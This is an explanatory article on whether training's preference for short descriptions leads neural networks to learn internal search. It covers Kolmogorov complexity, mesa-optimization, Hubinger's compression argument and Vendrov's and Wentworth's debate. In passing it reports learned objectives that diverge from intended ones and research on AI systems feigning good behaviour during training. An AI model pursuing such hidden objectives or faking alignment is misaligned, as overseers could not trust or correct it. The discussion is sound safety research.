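# Does pressure for short descriptions make trained systems search instead of storing a policy?

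## Policies, search and description length

In machine learning, engineers choose a task, a way of scoring performance and a type of system, and an automatic training process then finds a procedure that does the task. That procedure may consist of stored responses, rules of thumb, or a search through possible actions for a good one. AI safety researchers, who work on preventing harm from AI systems, disagree about which of these training tends to produce. Much of the disagreement is about simplicity. Training appears to favour simple solutions, and a search procedure can be short to write down even when a full list of the right actions would be enormous.

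### Three ways to find a route

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each situation an agent may meet, or to each history of observations it may have. For example, a robot might have to reach a destination on an 8 by 8 grid where some squares are walls. The robot can sense adjacent walls, and each turn it moves one square up, down, left or right. A policy for this robot gives a move for every pair of position and destination.

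One way to store the policy is a lookup table with one entry for each situation. With 64 positions and 63 possible destinations for each, the table has at most 4,032 entries. Each entry names one of four moves, which takes two bits, so the whole table fits in 8,064 bits. To act, the robot reads a single entry. But the table works for only one map, and when a wall moves, someone has to recompute many of the entries.

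A heuristic maps features of the situation to an action or an estimate without comparing many candidates. For example, the robot might step towards the destination's column if it is in a different column and the way is clear, and otherwise step towards the destination's row. This heuristic takes two lines, needs no map and works well on open ground. It fails when the destination lies straight ahead behind a wall, because every open move then leads away from the destination, so the robot stands still. Adding rules can fix such cases but makes the heuristic longer.

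Search means generating candidate actions or plans, scoring them against an objective and returning a good one. Breadth-first search, a standard method for grids, starts by writing 0 on the robot's square. It writes 1 on each open neighbour, then 2 on each unmarked open neighbour of those squares, and so on until it reaches the destination. Following the falling numbers from the destination back to the start gives a shortest route, and the robot takes the first step of that route. The candidates here are routes, and the objective is to arrive in as few steps as possible. The method also needs an environment model, which describes how actions change the situation and which outcomes count as success. Here the model consists of the map, the rule that walls stop movement, and the destination. If a wall moves, the map has to change but the search procedure stays the same.

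The costs of the three methods grow very differently with the size of the grid.

| | Storage, 8 by 8 grid | Storage, 1,000 by 1,000 grid | Work for one move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | Up to 8,064 bits | Up to about 2 trillion bits | One read |
| Heuristic | Two lines of rules | The same two lines | A few comparisons |
| Search | A short program and a 64-bit map | The same program and a map of one million bits | Up to 64 squares marked, or up to one million |

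A policy is therefore distinct from the procedure that carries it out. *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook on artificial intelligence, separates the agent function, which pairs every sequence of observations with an action, from the agent program that computes it. The chapter illustrates the difference with square roots, which engineers and schoolchildren once looked up in large printed tables, until pocket calculators replaced the tables with a five-line program.

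*Policy function approximations (PFAs)*, a guide to types of decision rule, distinguishes policies that map a state directly to a decision from policies that solve an optimization problem each time they act. It places both lookup tables and neural networks in the first group. This is a reasonable way to classify a network by its outward form, but it leaves open the disputed question of whether the computation inside a trained network amounts to a search. Mixtures are also common. For example, the strongest chess and Go programs have long combined a search written by programmers with heuristics learned in training. Some researchers also use "search" more broadly, for any general problem-solving routine, and this difference in usage explains part of the later disagreement.

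### How training selects a system

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. In the usual training method, gradient descent, a computer measures how badly the network performs on some examples, works out which small change to each weight would reduce the error, makes those changes and repeats this many times. The final weights, rather than instructions written by a person, define the network's procedure.

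Most of the debate describes this arrangement in terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent is an optimizer because it searches through settings of the weights. It is the base optimizer, the process that selects the learned system, and the measure it improves is the base objective. Natural selection is a base optimizer in the same sense, with organisms in place of networks, though they offer this comparison only as an analogy.

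Sometimes the learned system is itself an optimizer. Hubinger and colleagues call such a system a mesa-optimizer and its objective a mesa-objective. The term refers to the whole network, not to a separate agent inside it. A network that had learned the robot's lookup table would not be a mesa-optimizer, but one that had learned to spread numbers across the map and trace a route back would be. Its mesa-objective would be whatever it used to identify the destination square.

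The definition concerns internal structure, so good results don't prove that a system searches. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a bottle cap, which reliably keeps water in a bottle without running any optimization; its designer did the optimizing. Likewise, two networks might make identical moves on every training map while one stores the answers and the other computes them. Both would have the same training error, so something else must determine which one training produces, and simplicity is one candidate.

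Some trained networks plan. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an 8 by 8 grid and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves, with no explicit environment model and no built-in planning routine. But it had recurrent layers, which carry information from one step to the next and ran three times before each move.

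Bush and colleagues first trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. For each square, the probes predicted whether the agent would later step onto it or push a box off it, and in which direction, far more accurately than similar probes given only the board. Together, these predictions formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes dropped a promising route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers altered the internal plan, the agent's behaviour changed to match.

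This is good evidence that ordinary training can produce something close to search. The match with the 2019 definition is not exact, because Bush and colleagues asked whether the agent forms plans, evaluates them by their predicted consequences and acts on them, but did not require an explicitly represented objective. The network may also have learned something narrower than a textbook algorithm. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025), another study of a recurrent Sokoban network, reports a failure on a level enlarged to 40 by 40 squares, where the plan faded and would not extend beyond 10 to 15 squares, a limit that breadth-first search does not have. Neither study settles why training produced planning. Looking ahead helps in Sokoban, and that may be enough to explain it without any pressure for short descriptions.

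### Description length and Kolmogorov complexity

The description length of an object is the number of bits needed to specify it in a fixed code. Grünwald illustrates this in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* with three sequences of 10,000 bits. The first is 0001 repeated 2,500 times, which a one-line program can print. The second comes from tosses of a fair coin, and the shortest program that prints it is almost certainly a print command followed by the sequence itself. The third has about four times as many 0s as 1s but is otherwise irregular, and that imbalance alone makes it possible to encode the sequence in roughly 7,200 bits.

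When the code is a general-purpose programming language, the length of the shortest description is the Kolmogorov complexity, written *K*. For a string *x*, *K*(*x*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints *x* and halts. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, note that the definition extends to functions. A policy is a function, so its Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that takes any situation as input and returns the policy's action.

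Random data can rarely be compressed much, because there are too few short programs. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits but fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ programs shorter than *n* − *k* bits, and each program prints at most one string. So fewer than one string in 2ᵏ can be printed by a program more than *k* bits shorter than the string. If someone fills the robot's table with 4,032 moves drawn at random, the chance that any program can describe the table and save more than 20 bits is less than one in a million.

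A table of good moves is far more regular. On a grid without walls, the two-line heuristic reproduces every entry. On a grid with walls, a search program can regenerate the table from the map by running once for each pair of position and destination. If that program takes 250 characters at eight bits each, the program and map together take 2,064 bits, compared with 8,064 for the table. On the larger grid, they take about one million bits, compared with two trillion for the table. However, a short description of a policy need not be a search procedure, since the heuristic for the grid without walls involves no search.

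*Ruling Out Lookup Tables*, a post on the structure of agents, works out how small a table can be when its entries are encoded as efficiently as possible. Even then, the table grows with the number of inputs it covers, while a program that computes the function stays the same length. But when a system has to handle only a few inputs, the table may be shorter. A robot that always makes the same five-move trip needs ten bits of stored moves, which is less than any search program needs.

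For any two general-purpose programming languages, the values of the Kolmogorov complexity *K*(*x*) differ by at most a fixed number of bits, whatever *x* is. This is because the shortest program for *x* in one language can be turned into a program in the other by adding a translator, whose length doesn't depend on *x*. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation that reasonable languages would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands, which is negligible for a text as long as *War and Peace*. But there is no upper bound on the difference that holds for every pair of languages, and *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) points out that this matters a great deal for short strings.

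The choice of description language can change which of two short policies is shorter. If a search program takes 2,000 bits in some language and a rival set of rules takes 1,800, a language with a built-in route finder could reverse the order. Both would still be far shorter than a table of two trillion bits after any such change. The invariance theorem covers only general-purpose languages, and the weights of a fixed-size network are not a general-purpose language.

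Kolmogorov complexity has two further limitations when applied to real systems. No program can compute it for every input, so researchers use compression software or restricted codes to find upper bounds. It also ignores running time. *Measuring complexity* (2019) notes that a very short program may run for a very long time, while a program that just prints its data may be long but finish quickly. A robot could look for a route by trying every possible sequence of moves, which is even easier to write down than breadth-first search. For a route of 20 moves there are about a trillion sequences to try, but *K* does not include the time this takes. Other measures add a term for computation.

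The link from these definitions to training is simplicity bias, the tendency of a training process to select simpler functions among those that fit the data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) proposes to understand the bias in neural networks through the minimum description length principle. In the basic version that Grünwald sets out, the best hypothesis *H* for data *D* is the one that minimizes

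*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D* | *H*),

where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits that describe the hypothesis and *L*(*D* | *H*) the number that describe the data with its help. An imperfect rule can do well on this measure. Suppose a 400-bit heuristic gets 100 of the robot's 4,032 moves wrong. Each correction takes about 14 bits, 12 to identify the entry and two for the right move, so rule and corrections together need some 1,800 bits, slightly fewer than the search program with its map. On a much larger grid with many more exceptions, search would come out ahead. Whether gradient descent weighs anything like these quantities is a separate and contested matter.

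### The disputed claim

The claim is that training which favours short descriptions will tend to produce systems that search internally, because a search procedure and an objective can together be far shorter than an explicit statement of the resulting policy.

Whether a trained system searches matters to people who worry about the objectives of AI systems, because a system that searches has an objective that came from training and that no programmer wrote. This objective may agree with the intended one only in training. In an example from Hubinger and colleagues, an agent trained in mazes where every door is red may learn to seek red things instead of doors. If the doors are later blue, the agent will navigate competently to the wrong object.

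Proponents argue that compression selects for search. Some critics reply that gradient descent does not, because search takes a lot of computation and network training favors a different kind of simplicity. Others object that the same reasoning would also support conclusions that are plainly false.

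## The case that compression selects for search

The best-known argument for this claim comes from Hubinger and colleagues, who reason from three premises to a conclusion.

1. Some tasks demand a very complex policy.
2. Base optimizers generally favour learned systems of lower complexity.
3. A system that searches holds its policy in compressed form, because it stores a way to find good actions instead of the actions themselves.
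4. Other things being equal, training therefore favours systems that search.

The main examples are Go, chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess. These games have far too many positions to list, but a single strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, plays well from all of them. The argument doesn't apply to tic-tac-toe, where a few simple rules give perfect play without search. Compression is also unlikely to help a classifier trained on random noise. The argument works best for tasks whose details vary widely but share a common structure.

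A searching system can also leave out facts it can find while running. For example, a route planner that reads a map at the start of each trip does not have to store any streets. Hubinger and colleagues count this as another way search shortens the description, and their maze example depends on it.

### A bound on the length of a policy

Kolmogorov complexity makes the third premise precise. If a policy is the result of a search, then

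*K*(policy) ≤ *K*(search) + *K*(environment model) + *K*(objective) + constant.

The search term is the length of a general procedure that takes a model and an objective and returns a good action. The environment model covers only how actions change the situation, including any facts the system cannot observe. The objective is the test that separates good outcomes from bad ones. The constant covers the few instructions that connect the three parts. The bound holds because joining the three programs with these instructions gives a program for the policy, provided that each of the three marks its own end. The shortest program for the policy cannot be longer than this combined program.

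Nothing on the right-hand side has to grow with the number of situations. In chess, the search could follow every line of play to the end of the game, the model would be the rules, and the objective would be checkmate. A program of a few thousand characters would then describe perfect play, although no computer could finish running it. Hubinger and colleagues themselves conjecture that a penalty on running time would make mesa-optimizers less likely.

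The sum can also overstate the length of a searching system. Evan Hubinger's *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (evhub, 2022) uses the same three terms to compare the complexity of different searching systems. Robert Kirk commented on the post that the objective may need only a short pointer to a concept the model already contains. For example, if a robot's map marks the exit, "reach the exit" adds very few bits.

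However, this is only an upper bound, and the policy may have a shorter description that involves no search. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked whether someone who knows a person's policy could recover the person's goals by finding the simplest planner and reward function that together produce it. They argue that no such pair can be much simpler than the policy itself, because applying the planner to the reward function gives the policy in one short step. So a search procedure with an objective can be far shorter than an explicit list, but not much shorter than the policy's shortest description. The compression argument therefore works only if search is that shortest description, or close to it.

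Armstrong and Mindermann also describe pairs that are about as short as any but from which an observer can learn nothing about goals. In one pair, the reward function gives 1 to whatever action the policy prescribes and 0 to every other action, and the planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward. Such a system searches in the literal sense, because it compares candidates against an objective. But the objective contains the whole policy, which could be a lookup table. A short description therefore doesn't guarantee a system that searches and has a simple, general goal, which is the kind of system that worries safety researchers.

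### Where the pressure for simplicity comes from

The second premise is about training. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, in *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the forum version of this part of their paper, list three channels through which simplicity bias can act:

- **Explicit penalties.** Engineers can add a charge for large weights to the training error, or design a network so that its parts share weights or have few connections.
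- **Architecture.** Even without a penalty, neural networks are more likely to fit a simple function to their training data than a complicated one.
- **Limited capacity.** The size of a network limits the complexity of the functions it can represent, so training for performance has to squeeze as much as it can out of the available room.

These channels do not all act in the same circumstances. Suppose a network has room for 10,000 bits, a lookup table for its task takes 8,000 and a search procedure takes 2,000. A penalty on every bit would favour the search procedure. Limited capacity would make no difference, since both fit, but it would rule out a table of 20,000 bits even if nothing else in training favoured simplicity. A penalty on large weights does not necessarily penalise long programs.

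The argument also works only if "simple" means the same thing in all its premises. *Risks from Learned Optimization* discusses complexity in general terms. *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a study of whether AI systems might feign good behaviour during training, interprets Hubinger as measuring simplicity by how long a network's algorithm would be if rewritten in a language such as Python. It describes much of the discussion as vague about this notion of simplicity and about in what sense gradient descent selects for it.

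Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that a hypothetical base optimizer that always chose the shortest source code would choose an optimizer, but they say this is less clear for realistic base optimizers. Gradient descent moves in small steps, so it can reach a search procedure only along a path where performance keeps improving, at least approximately. Part of a search procedure may be useless without the rest. For example, a robot that has learned to spread distances across its map gains nothing from them until it can also trace a route back. They add that developers of many systems in 2019 used far more computation to train a model than to run it, which favoured preparing good heuristics in advance. They expected mesa-optimization mainly in systems more advanced than those of the time.

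Hubinger restated the case in a 2021 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. The host, Daniel Filan, asked in what "language" optimizers are simple, and suggested the size of a network's weights and its number of layers as candidates. Hubinger said he did not know how hard it would be to write a search procedure in network weights, but he guessed that it is not that hard, at least in a network with enough layers to produce possibilities and then refine them. The step from search having short code to gradient descent preferring it therefore rested on a guess. He acknowledged that he had no strong results, because researchers did not understand the biases of network training well enough.

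### Compactness and the stronger claim

In *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (2022), AI safety researcher John Wentworth, writing as johnswentworth, gives a reason to expect compact solutions even without a penalty for longer ones. The fewer parameters a policy needs, the more parameters can take any value without changing its behavior. The policy then accounts for a larger share of the network's possible settings, so training is more likely to find it.

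A small example shows how strong this effect could be. In a network with 1,000 weights, each with 16 distinguishable values, a policy that fixes 100 weights leaves 900 free, so 16⁹⁰⁰ settings implement it. A policy that fixes 200 weights has 16⁸⁰⁰ settings. If training drew at random from the settings that fit the data, it would find the first policy 16¹⁰⁰ (more than 10¹²⁰) times as often as the second. But gradient descent does not draw at random, and the number of weights a procedure needs may differ greatly from the length of its code.

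Wentworth's post uses "search" in a wider sense, for any process that takes a problem or goal from a fairly broad range and returns a plan that solves it. Such a process can call itself on subproblems. To plan a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle, it can first use the same stored procedure to plan the drive to Sacramento. It can also generate heuristics instead of storing them, for example by ignoring some of the constraints and solving the easier problem that remains. In a maze without walls, the shortest route is a straight line, so the straight-line distance to the exit is a useful guide to which passages to try first. Both methods let one short procedure solve many problems without trying every plan.

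Wentworth has drawn a stronger conclusion from compactness elsewhere. Some researchers expect training to produce a collection of separate computations, each triggered by certain situations and steering towards something that was correlated with reward in the past. He thinks compactness probably rules this out, insofar as the collection takes much more space than a search procedure with one or a few simple objectives. His conclusion depends on that difference in length, but he measures neither.

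One reply was that the same compression can apply to objectives. A system could store a short generator that produces an objective suited to the current situation, instead of storing one fixed objective. Its goals would then change with the situation, much as the rival view predicts, but its description could still be short. Wentworth explained that he expected a general problem-solving routine, perhaps only one, and that it might well contain stored solutions and heuristics specific to its environment. His critic answered that "situation-triggered computations" had meant roughly this, so the two sides were closer than the phrase "rule out" suggests.

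The wider definition also weakens the link to mesa-optimization, because a general and compact problem-solver need not generate candidates and score them. Oliver Sourbut pointed out in a comment on johnswentworth's post that the definition seems to include using a direct formula to solve a least-squares problem, such as fitting a line to data. The formula gives a solution without comparing alternatives.

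### The single maze, in numbers

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument with a system that has to output a path through a maze. If the maze is long and complicated, a list of every turn has a long description, whereas a general path-finding algorithm is fairly short. So a base optimizer that selects for short programs might find a system that can solve all mazes, even though it was trained on only one.

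They give no figures, but the path length at which search becomes the shorter description can be estimated. At two bits per turn, as for the robot's moves, a path of *N* turns takes 2*N* bits. The 250-character search program assumed earlier takes 2,000 bits, so it is shorter than any path of more than 1,000 turns. The break-even *N* is the program's length in bits divided by the number of bits per turn. If every junction offers only left or right, a turn takes one bit and the break-even rises to 2,000 turns. If the program also needs 1,000 characters, it rises to 8,000.

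The path has to be irregular as well as long. A path that alternates left and right 5,000 times can be described by a loop with two instructions, and a search procedure is unlikely to be shorter. Even on irregular paths, a rule that doesn't search can be shorter than one that does. In a maze whose walls all connect to the outer boundary, someone who keeps one hand on the wall will eventually reach the exit. This rule compares no candidate routes, and a program for it might take only 60 characters, or 480 bits. If detours into dead ends don't matter, compression would favour wall-following over breadth-first search, however long the path.

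The example also assumes that the system receives the maze as input. The layout then adds nothing to the description length, because it is not part of the learned program. Otherwise, a searching system has to store the layout. On a square grid, a simple code uses two bits per cell, one for a wall on the right and one for a wall below. A path that never visits a cell twice cannot have more turns than the maze has cells, so in these codes the path never takes more bits than the maze. It usually takes far fewer, because it passes through only some of the cells.

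For instance, a maze of 100 by 100 cells takes 20,000 bits to store, and a path of 1,500 turns takes 3,000. If the maze is given as input, the 2,000-bit program is shorter than the path. If the maze must be stored too, the total is 22,000 bits, more than seven times as much as the path. A short program that generates the maze could reduce this total, but an irregular maze has no such program. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (Harwood, Faustino and Altair, 2026) proves a related result for random environments. With *n* states and *m* actions, an optimal policy carries exactly *n* log *m* bits about the environment, which takes *nm*(*n* − 1) probabilities to specify.

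Storing the maze can still take fewer bits if the system has to find many routes through it. The table shows the number of bits for each approach in the same 100 by 100 maze.

| Task | Stored answers | Search, maze as input | Search, maze stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| One path of 1,500 turns | 3,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| From any cell to one exit | About 20,000 | 2,000 | 22,000 |
| From any cell to any other | About 200 million | 2,000 | 22,000 |

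The robot from the earlier grid example belongs in the last row, which is why search had the shorter description there even with the map included. Hubinger and colleagues' maze belongs in the first row. Their conclusion is correct for a system that sees the maze and has to produce a long, irregular path, but a system trained to repeat one path through a maze it can't see would do better to memorize the path.

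### Variety is a separate argument

Hubinger and colleagues also argue that varied environments favor search because it generalizes well. People often conflate this with the compression argument, but it depends on limited training effort, not on a preference for short programs. Without search, the base optimizer has to prepare heuristics for every kind of case, whereas a system that searches can work out what to do in the case it faces.

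They support this with a toy model. It measures optimization by how many times a process can halve the set of options it is choosing from, so picking the best of 1,024 options takes ten halvings, or ten "bits". These are units of selection, not of description length. Suppose the base optimizer has *P* bits to spend and the environment consists of *M* cases, each requiring a completely different policy. Building a system that can itself apply *x* bits of optimization costs *f*(*x*), and the rest of the budget is spread evenly over the cases. Each case then receives

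(*P* − *f*(*x*)) / *M* + *x*.

For example, let *P* be 1,000 bits, and suppose a system that applies 20 bits to each case takes 600 bits to build. With 10 cases, heuristics alone give each case 100 bits, while search gives it 40 + 20 = 60. With 100 cases, heuristics give 10 bits and search gives 4 + 20 = 24. Search gives more bits per case when the number of cases, *M*, exceeds *f*(*x*)/*x*, which is 30 here.

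One assumption of the model is that a searching system is about equally hard to build for any environment. A commenter on the forum version called this plainly false, because a practical search procedure has to contain knowledge about its domain or it will repeat work already done in training. The reply was that the difficulty does vary, but relatively little. Another commenter objected that search generalizes only if the system can accurately determine its options, their consequences and the value of those consequences. In terms of the earlier bound, a good search procedure is of little use in a new environment if the system's model of that environment is wrong.

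The two arguments differ most clearly for the single maze. With one case, the toy model favours search only if *x* is greater than *f*(*x*), so variety gives almost no reason to expect search, but a strong enough preference for short programs still could. A training process with no such preference might produce search if it faced thousands of different mazes and had too little time to prepare for each. In practice the two pressures often act together, because variety also makes the list of correct actions longer.

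Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post by johnswentworth, described another pressure of the second kind. Agents in the real world often face problems whose solutions they cannot have memorized, and if failure is fatal, selection directly favours general problem-solving. Wentworth agreed that his post had missed this. Ivan Vendrov rejected the compactness argument as applied to the networks of the time, but the post still moved him substantially towards expecting training to produce something like A*, a standard path-finding method guided by heuristics. The existence of general methods for generating heuristics persuaded him.

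## The case that gradient descent does not select for search

The compression argument assumes that training favours short programs. Ivan Vendrov rejects this assumption in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). He argues that human programmers look for the shortest program that solves a problem, whereas gradient descent selects for the best answers that a fixed amount of computation can give. Search takes up computation that a better direct policy could use, and he thinks any bias gradient descent has towards short programs is too weak to make up for this.

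Vendrov uses "search" narrowly, to mean comparing candidates, and he counts a process as more search-like the more candidates it considers. His central examples of search are A* and gradient descent, and his central counterexample is a thermostat.

### Short programs and fixed budgets

Programmers' time usually costs far more than computer time, so programmers write code that is short and easy to check, even if it runs slowly. Vendrov thinks that when nothing limits running time, the shortest exact solution to a problem is usually some form of search with a simple objective. His extreme example is bogosort, which shuffles a list at random until it is in order. Hardly any sorting program is shorter. But 10 different items have about 3.6 million orders and 20 have more than two quintillion, so bogosort is useful only for very short lists.

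Engineers set a network's computing budget when they choose the number and size of its layers. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to get the best approximate answers from that budget, and the network gains nothing by leaving part of it unused. Vendrov gives the example of a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiply-and-add operations per step and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results.

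If such a network searches further ahead, it has fewer operations for each position and so judges each one more crudely. Suppose a player in a simple game has 30 possible moves each turn. A direct policy can use all five billion operations on the current position. A search that covers every move and every reply has 900 positions to judge, with about 5.6 million operations for each. Searching one move further raises this to 27,000 positions, with only about 185,000 operations for each.

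The limit on serial steps can matter even more. Suppose the robot runs breadth-first search outward from its destination, numbering each square by its distance, and then steps to the neighbouring square with the lowest number. If each round of numbering takes one serial step, 50 steps are enough for any 8 by 8 grid, where the longest detours take about 40 moves. On a 1,000 by 1,000 grid, most trips need more than 50 steps, and the map takes 125 kilobytes, so it would not fit in the memory either.

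This argument removes a reason to expect search, but it does not show that direct policies work better. Which works better in the game depends on whether crude judgements of 27,000 positions lead to better moves than a careful judgement of one. In the comments on his post, Vendrov made the stronger claim that search is not the most efficient use of computation for modern tasks and network designs, but he gave no measurements. He was more cautious in the post itself, where he wrote that nobody really knows what kinds of program gradient descent selects in realistic environments.

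Vendrov also tentatively concluded that if the preference for explicit search comes from human programmers, an AI system that writes conventional code may share it. An agent trained end to end by gradient descent could then be safer in practice than a tool that writes programs on request. He added that short programs are not always predictable. One of his examples is a one-line rule that halves a number if it is even and otherwise triples it and adds one. The sequences it produces are very hard to predict.

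### Where Vendrov still expected search

Vendrov made an exception for tasks with few regularities to exploit, such as solving randomly generated mazes. If there are no shortcuts to learn, nothing works better than search, and even a weak preference for simplicity could lead gradient descent to select it.

Sokoban is a reasonable test of this exception because its levels vary. The recurrent network in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* had only nine layers of sequential computation for each move, but it learned to plan. It carried its plan in memory from one move to the next, so it could spread the work over many moves. It had also, in effect, learned to get more computation by waiting. Earlier research on the same network found that it often paused for a few steps before acting, and that its plan changed faster during these pauses.

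To test whether waiting helps, Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of 1,000 levels. Its internal plans became more accurate with each extra round of computation. In copies of the network saved during training, extra time helped the agent solve more levels only once its internal representation of the plan was well developed.

These networks did not rely only on planning. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* reports that erasing the memory of 37 of the channels that held the plan reduced the agent's success rate by 41.3%. Erasing 37 other channels, which held mostly short-term information and some rules for choosing moves, reduced it by 10.5%. This result fits Vendrov's exception well, but it provides little evidence about tasks where good shortcuts exist.

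Vendrov's argument also allows for systems that pursue goals without searching. He took the distinction between selection and control from Abram Demski's *Selection vs Control*, a response to the 2019 paper on mesa-optimizers. In Demski's terms, a selection process can try out many options and compare them, while a control process gets only one path through the world and has to correct its course as it goes. A thermostat, for example, controls by comparing the temperature of the room with a target and switching the heating on or off. A guided missile may steer by a formula, using a simple model of where its target is. Vendrov thought gradient descent might well produce controllers, including hierarchies of them.

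Vendrov guessed that, at a given level of ability, search is more likely than control to fail catastrophically in new situations, but that very capable systems of either kind could be lethal.

Demski's distinction between search and control is less sharp than Vendrov's argument might suggest. Demski points out that the best known way to build a very powerful controller is to put a search inside it, as chess programmers do. He also describes how search turns into control. When evaluating an option takes little computation, a system can check them all. As each evaluation takes more, the system can check fewer options, until it has to produce a single option without checking it and is purely a controller. A fixed limit on computation also favors control, but how strongly depends on how much computation each evaluation takes.

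Vendrov's last exception is a future in which engineers have to train a network across many distant computers. The limited bandwidth between them might create pressure for short descriptions. He believed that evolution is under such pressure because a genome is small, but that current network training is not.

### Wentworth's reply and what Vendrov conceded

Wentworth replied that good search does not work by listing complete plans and checking each one. In his example, someone planning a grocery trip has little free time but a dozen stores to choose from, so they choose a time first, then a store near where they will be, and leave the exact route for later. If there were 40 free slots, 12 stores and five routes to each, there would be 2,400 complete plans, but choosing the time, store and route in turn would mean considering at most 57 options.

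Wentworth agreed that generating candidates at random scales very badly with problem size. In his view, most of the work is breaking a large problem into small ones, for which trying out candidates takes little computation. The heuristics for breaking up problems also tend to depend more on the environment than on the goal. For example, someone short of time does well to choose a time slot first, whether they are planning a meeting, a workout or a holiday. A network could therefore store such a heuristic once and use it for many goals.

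This directly answers the budget argument, because it reduces the number of candidates that search has to evaluate. Vendrov accepted much of it. It moved him towards expecting something like A*, despite the computation it requires, and he added Wentworth's arguments to the caveats in his post.

He agreed with Wentworth that search has an advantage because it can call itself on subproblems, but he thought this applied only to recurrent networks, which can reuse their weights. Transformers, the design behind most language models, pass each input through a fixed series of layers with separate weights.

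Vendrov still rejected the compression argument for the training methods of the time, because he believed that gradient descent with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours networks with small weights rather than short programs. Another commenter, Lucius Bushnaq, suggested that the two preferences might be roughly equivalent. Vendrov replied that his position would depend on whether this was true. He also doubted that large language models could shrink as much as the compactness argument seemed to imply.

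Vladimir Nesov argued that training tends to find simple behaviours because they fill more of the space of possible weights. Vendrov replied with the example of a network made of a single square matrix. Some matrices map different inputs to the same output, and each of these simpler behaviours can arise from more weight settings than any behaviour that keeps all inputs distinct. But a random matrix almost certainly keeps all inputs distinct, and usually can't be described more briefly than by listing its entries.

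In that example, each simple behaviour has an advantage, but simple behaviours are so rare that the advantage makes almost no difference. Deep networks trained on structured data may be different, but the example shows that the volume argument needs further assumptions about the network and about which behaviours count as the same.

### Inventing a steam engine

Another objection to Vendrov's post came from a commenter who considered search central to human abilities and asked what kind of algorithm could match people without it. Vendrov answered that humans owe their success mainly to language and imitation, which let them accumulate knowledge and coordinate on a huge scale, not to being especially good at search as individuals.

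The commenter replied that culture and search can both matter. The commenter argued that a collection of heuristics could build a printing press or a steam engine only if a long process of evolutionary trial and error had first produced the right heuristics, but humans built steam engines without generations of selection for skill at building them.

This is a good argument that people can solve problems for which neither evolution nor training prepared them, but it doesn't show how they do it. An inventor might compare many designs, or adapt a familiar pump and correct one fault at a time. Culture can also supply some of the trial and error, because each engineer starts from designs that earlier engineers tested. Even then, someone has to propose changes and reject the bad ones, so some of the search is spread across several people instead of being done by one.

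The argument also gives no support to a preference for short descriptions, since tasks that demand new solutions could favour search without one.

Vendrov's own counterexample was AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft at a very high level. He thought it probably does not evaluate many possibilities before acting. The commenter was unsure about AlphaStar but counted even the policy network of AlphaZero, a program for chess, shogi and Go, as performing search. Vendrov was much less sure that this network, which learns to imitate the results of a search, performs search itself. The commenter suggested that they might be using different definitions, and Vendrov agreed that they probably were.

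### Two meanings of search

Vendrov's narrow sense of search and Wentworth's wide one, which covers any general problem-solver, agree about some procedures but not others.

| Procedure | Narrow sense | Wide sense |
|---|---|---|
| A* or gradient descent | Search | Search |
| A person solving a hard problem with a few dozen candidates | Barely search | Search |
| Gauss–Jordan elimination, which solves linear equations by fixed arithmetic | Not search | Disputed |
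| Thermostat | Not search | Not search |
| Lookup table | Not search | Not search |

One commenter objected that the wide sense seemed to include lookup tables and every other way of solving a problem. Wentworth replied that it excludes methods that work for only a few problems. Alex Turner, who posts as TurnTrout, suggested the name "general-purpose planning" instead, but Wentworth wanted to keep the association with A* and similar algorithms. He thinks these don't fit the common picture of search as generating whole plans and discarding the bad ones.

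Oliver Sourbut proposed a sense of "search" between the two, in which a system searches if it proposes solutions and evaluates them, even if it accepts the first one. For example, an experienced engineer might think of one method, check that it suits the problem and use it, looking for another only if the check fails. This kind of search can take very little computation, so Vendrov's budget argument is weak against it.

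The compression argument needs only the wide sense of "search", because its bound on description length holds whether or not the procedure compares candidates. But the 2019 definition of a mesa-optimizer uses the narrow sense, so the argument can apply to a system that is not a mesa-optimizer under that definition.

Wentworth defended the wide sense as the one that matters for mesa-optimization. Vendrov's case is mainly against the narrow sense, since he argues that search needs more resources as the number of candidates grows. The commenter who raised steam engines thought that a lack of narrow search would matter little for AI safety. Vendrov said his own sense was not quite that narrow, because he meant systems that behave as if they were comparing solutions, especially in situations unlike their training. His definition therefore refers to behaviour, while Hubinger and colleagues define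 an optimizer only by its internal structure.

*Searching for Search* (2022) concludes that researchers do not really know what search is beyond the familiar examples. Definitions are only part of the dispute, because even if search is defined broadly, it remains unclear whether gradient descent selects one general procedure over many specialised ones. A general problem-solver needs extra computation to work out things that a specialised network could have stored.

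### Networks without loops

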